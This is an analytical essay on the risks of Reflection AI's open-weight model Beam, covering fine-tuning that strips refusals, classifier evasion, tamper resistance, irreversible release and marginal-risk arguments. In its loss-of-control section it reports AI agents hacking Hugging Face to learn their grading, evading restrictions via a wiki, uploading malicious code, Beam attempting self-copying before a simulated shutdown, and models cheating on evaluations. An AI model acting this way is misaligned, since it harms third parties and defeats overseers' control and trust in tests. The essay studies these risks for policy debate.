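Beam's refusal rates help predict how it responds when ordinary users, or customers who keep the model as it is, ask for something dangerous, but they are close to irrelevant once someone has removed the refusals. Beam compares best with other open-weight models on refusals, so the most favourable part of Reflection's evidence is also the part an attacker can most easily invalidate by changing the model.

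The Limited rating could still hold after a worst-case fine-tuning test, since an altered Beam might add little to the harm that stronger open-weight models already make possible. Reflection could have checked this as OpenAI did, by training a copy towards harm and comparing it with unaltered rivals. Without such a test, the rating covers only the model as Reflection shipped it, and extending it to altered copies means assuming that they are no more dangerous relative to their competitors.

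### Protections that can follow the weights

Reflection has not published a direct reply to the misuse objection. The closest thing is Deutscher's description of measuring tools that can alert a customer when fine-tuning has accidentally weakened the guardrails. These tools don't stop anyone from deliberately weakening the guardrails, and an attacker could use the same measurements to confirm that the guardrails are gone.

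Companies that host Beam for others can also put a classifier in front of it, and several classifiers are free. Mistral, a French AI company, recently released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Beam is too large for ordinary computers, so many people will probably use it through a host. A host that filters requests and watches for abuse restores some of the control that a closed developer has. A hostile user can avoid these checks by running Beam on a rented server or finding a host that does not filter.

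Publishing a classifier's weights also makes it easier for attackers to develop prompts that evade it, as Fortune (2025) explained when OpenAI released classifiers of its own. A host may therefore do better to combine a public classifier with private checks.

In November 2026 Reflection launched Laser, a tool that uses AI agents to search an organisation's systems for security holes. According to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*, only vetted security teams may use it, and only for defence. This restriction is sensible for a hacking tool, and it shows that Reflection sees value in knowing who its users are, though it cannot know who downloads Beam.

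### How far tamper resistance has come

A more lasting solution would be to build models that are hard to alter for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, including several about making models resist such changes. They write that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning slow and expensive.

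Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has produced the best results so far. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals with fairly little training, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes much more. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and made that knowledge harder to restore with a small number of examples. In one case, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

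Filtering training data seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss, but researchers who examined that filter found that it did not work. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a model without it would be worse at ordinary security work. A model that can browse the web may also be able to look up some of what it never learned.

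Developers can also try to train models so that their safeguards resist later tampering, but in May 2026 researchers reported that defences against harmful fine-tuning still fail against simple attacks. As of July, no open-weight developer had convincingly shown in public how to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would ruin it.

As Reflection describes it, Beam's safety training aims to improve refusals, not to make them survive retraining. Protection against a determined attacker would therefore depend mostly on data filtering, and there is some evidence that the filtering falls short on biology. Beam ranked first in the test of laboratory work with human pathogens, which would be strange if Reflection had thoroughly removed that subject from the training data.

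## Irreversible release and loss of control, and the replies

If someone discovers next year that Beam contains more information about dangerous pathogens than its tests revealed, Reflection can publish a corrected version, but it cannot withdraw the old one. Critics of open frontier weights therefore object that a model found to be dangerous after release stays public, and that nobody can stop every copy of a model that acts against human intentions. These critics are writing about open frontier models in general, not about Reflection.

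### No way to recall the weights

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point in a July 2026 statement on the company's website. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones because developers can hardly monitor their use and can never withdraw them.

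Reflection was one of the 25 original signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July. Reflection and the other signatories acknowledge that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control", but argue that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response.

A closed developer can change course after launch. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for hacking. It also added monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Reflection AI wants something similar for the copies of its models that it hosts. In its latest safety job advertisement, it asks for systems that detect and act on misuse, both live and afterwards, but it can't extend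 those systems to a copy on somebody else's server.

Testing before release therefore has to catch almost everything, and FutureSearch reports a White House exemption that meant no government review had to back it up. The Next Web describes a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, which reportedly does not cover open ones so far. Neither source quotes an official text, so it is unclear whether officials explicitly exempted open models or just left them out. Even if the framework had covered Beam, a review limited to cyber risk would not have examined the model's biology results or its behaviour under shutdown.

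Tests before release have well-known weaknesses. Some testers told Axios they now get days with a new model instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise evaluations. Limited access is mainly a problem with closed models. Publishing the weights solves it, but then it is too late for the results to prevent the release.

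Beam's results will also become outdated. Reflection concedes that better agent software could raise the hacking score, and anyone can write that software later. On the other hand, old weights may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws a model can exploit, though this is much more plausible for software than for infectious disease.

### Losing control: incidents and fears

The best-known recent loss-of-control incidents come from closed developers. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, the site that now hosts Beam's weights, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other cases, in which some agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions, and others attacked a software repository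 and tried to upload malicious code.

Keeping a model private doesn't prevent this. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal tests. Reflection faces the same risk whenever it trains a model, whether or not it releases it.

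Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had permanently deactivated the model involved, according to a reporter's notes that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2*. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can switch off only its own copies. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. Mowshowitz supports the bill but notes that it covers only hosted models, since open weights cannot have a kill switch.

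Mowshowitz, the most emphatic of these critics, argues that open frontier models are unsafe and that "nothing can fix this". He fears that very advanced models will circulate without enforceable limits, some acting for hostile users and others on no one's behalf. He expects smaller disasters from deliberate misuse to come first, which would give people a chance to react, but doubts that they would act before someone gets hurt.

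Nothing like this seems to have happened with an open-weight model so far. Beam did try to copy itself before a shutdown, but only in a simulation. A real copy would need about a terabyte of memory, so it would have to run on large servers whose owner could switch them off. Anyone who runs Beam can also stop their own copy. A fault that appears in thousands of copies at once would be harder to handle, because nobody has a list of who runs them. As hardware gets cheaper and small models improve, the need for large servers will offer less protection.

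Closed developers have not solved the problem either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, found that measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped" and that companies mostly describe open research questions. Reflection published its framework after this review. Its job advertisement lists some of the same questions as future work, including how to monitor a model's reasoning and how to build safety that survives tampering. These are sensible questions to research, but planning to study them does not answer the objection.

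### Stronger open models already exist

Reflection's best argument for releasing Beam comes from its risk framework, which rates a model by the risk it adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models. This is a general standard, not a reply to a named critic.

FutureSearch scores the best open model at 46 and Beam at 30. If we treat the score as a measure of danger, the most dangerous model an attacker could download scored 46 both before and after Beam's release, so by this argument Beam added no danger. Even without the Chinese models, Beam might not have raised the maximum, because Meta had published a larger model a day earlier. According to Marshall, Meta calls that model the most capable US open-weight model to date.

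Beam did better on some tests than its overall score suggests. It narrowly came first in the test on human pathogens, and only one other model matched or beat it on the hard hacking puzzles. Reflection also advertises that Beam needs fewer tokens to finish a task, which helps attackers too. Beam's marginal risk is therefore probably small, but not zero.

The argument changes when a release is stronger than every open model already available. On the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in late October, the best models with released weights scored 32, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 but was not yet available to download. Its release would raise the highest open score by 14 points. Reflection could then publish a model that scored 45 and still say it had added nothing, although the same model would have added 13 points the day before Kimi's release. If Reflection instead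 published a model that scored 50, it would be responsible for the last four points and could not point to a stronger open model.

Reflection hopes to reach that position. FutureSearch considers this unlikely before 2028, but notes that the lead changes every month or two. Reflection could then argue that it had merely published something a few weeks before a competitor would have. That argument is weaker because it depends on a forecast about other companies, and Reflection could not undo the release if the forecast proved wrong.

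OpenAI used marginal risk more cautiously when it released gpt-oss in 2025. It compared its deliberately harmful version of the model with other open models and with o3, a closed model below OpenAI's "High" danger level. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the harmful version performed worse than o3. OpenAI therefore had an absolute limit as well as a comparison, whereas Reflection defines its Limited rating by comparison alone.

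### Attackers and defenders

The signatories of the open letter argue that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. The best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to help defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, The Next Web reports. He argues that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Still, the willingness to help with hacking that SaferAI found in GLM-5.2 can make the model useful to defenders as well as attackers, because someone analysing a live attack may not have time to work around a model's refusals.

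Delangue and Papadatos may both be right, but about different victims. Hugging Face is a technology company with staff who can put a large model to work within hours, which most hospitals don't have. One successful defence also doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. In the Anthropic statement responding to the letter, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. This is a forecast, and Amodei wants rigorous tests before release to settle the question. But the forecast is a good reason not to apply a lesson from computer security to pandemics.

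Reflection AI signed the letter and so endorses the argument about defenders, but its own plan is more selective. In the job advertisement, it says it wants to build defensive tools for cybersecurity and biology and provide them, along with "more capable models over time", to vetted security teams. Its security tool Laser already works this way. Vetting gives defenders a head start over attackers. It also weakens the case for publishing weights to help defenders, because it shows that a developer can help many of them without publishing anything. Open weights still help defenders who can't pass the vetting, need to work offline or don't trust the supplier.

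### What inspection can fix

Reflection AI argues that openness lets outsiders find faults, and writes on its research page that technology flourishes when it is "open to interrogation". The benefit is real, since the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier.

Open weights are harder to inspect and fix than open-source software. A programmer who finds a bug in source code can often point to the faulty line and write a fix that others can check. Weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them for dangerous tendencies the way they can read code for bugs. Researchers may find such a tendency by testing the model, but fixing it usually means more training. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the letter's safety argument applies to true open software but mostly not to open weights. Amodei also doubts that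 open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards.

Inspection doesn't make a release reversible either. If an outside researcher finds a serious flaw in Beam, careful users can switch to a repaired version, but an attacker can keep the old one and now knows what to look for. The research still helps defenders and improves the next model.

Mowshowitz suggests another way to get much of this benefit: letting selected researchers examine a model's internals without putting the weights online. The weights could still leak, as the first Llama's did after Meta sent download links to many people. The researchers would also depend on the developer's goodwill, a problem Chan already sees in closed testing. Publishing the weights removes this dependence, so inspection is a strong argument for opening models whose worst-case risk is low. Controlled access looks better for a model that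 may be dangerous.

### Power in a few hands

Reflection's broadest argument for openness is that it stops a small group from controlling superintelligence. The letter's signatories also argue on safety grounds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The Hugging Face breach gives this some support, since one company's experiment harmed an outsider that had no say in it.

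Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers benefit when open models face more scrutiny. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses.

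The letter's supporters also have commercial interests. Mowshowitz argues that chip makers and other technology companies want AI models to become cheap because they sell the products that go with them. Nvidia signed the letter and has invested in Reflection. More than 270 organisations eventually signed, according to Microsoft. They included OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed, so a signature is weak evidence of how a company will handle its own releases.

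Irreversibility is an advantage here because nobody can take Beam away from a hospital or a government that has downloaded it, even if Reflection changes its policy or gets a new owner. FutureSearch cites a report that Nvidia is in talks to increase its stake in Reflection or buy the company. But owning a copy of Beam doesn't give anyone the means to train its successor. Even Reflection rents computing from SpaceX, for about $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

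Mowshowitz thinks that open frontier models could eventually concentrate power rather than spread it. If anyone could run a dangerous enough model, governments might respond with mass surveillance, leaving people less free than if the model had not been released. This argument depends on how dangerous the models become, so it is weak when applied to Beam and much stronger when applied to the superintelligence that Reflection wants to open.

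### Making openness depend on evidence

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an alternative to choosing between open and closed models. Under their scheme, a developer opens a model only when there is credible evidence that it can effectively mitigate the risks, and withholds or restricts access when there is a credible threat of misuse. Commercial pressure and a general belief in openness don't count as reasons for release.

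Thinking Machines, another US open-weight developer and the maker of Inkling, has adopted a similar approach. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it will ask whether a model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. It plans to release models in stages and choose "the most open option the evidence supports" each time.

Reflection's framework also requires an assessment before release, but it sets a different burden of proof. Suppose a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and five published models could already help just as well. Reflection could rate the new model Limited because it adds nothing. Özcan and colleagues would keep its weights private unless there was evidence that somebody could contain the danger. Their rule would do little good in this example, because the novice can use one of the other five. It matters most for the first such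 model, which Reflection's framework should also flag if the tests detect the danger.

Reflection already uses some of the tools of tiered release. Beam had a short early-access period, and only vetted teams can use Laser. But Reflection has not said that a higher risk rating would keep a model at one of these stages. That commitment would bring its framework much closer to the proposal without requiring it to give up open models.

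One company's tiers cannot stop another developer from publishing a model that the first considers too dangerous to open, as Özcan and colleagues observe. They therefore want common standards, and Amodei says testing would have to be global and include China. Tiers also depend on tamper-resistant safeguards, which no developer has convincingly shown yet. Until one does, a strict version of the scheme would keep the weights of truly dangerous models private. Thinking Machines is studying whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, and Amodei calls joint work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training promising. If such work succeeds, a developer could publish a strong general model without its most dangerous skills.
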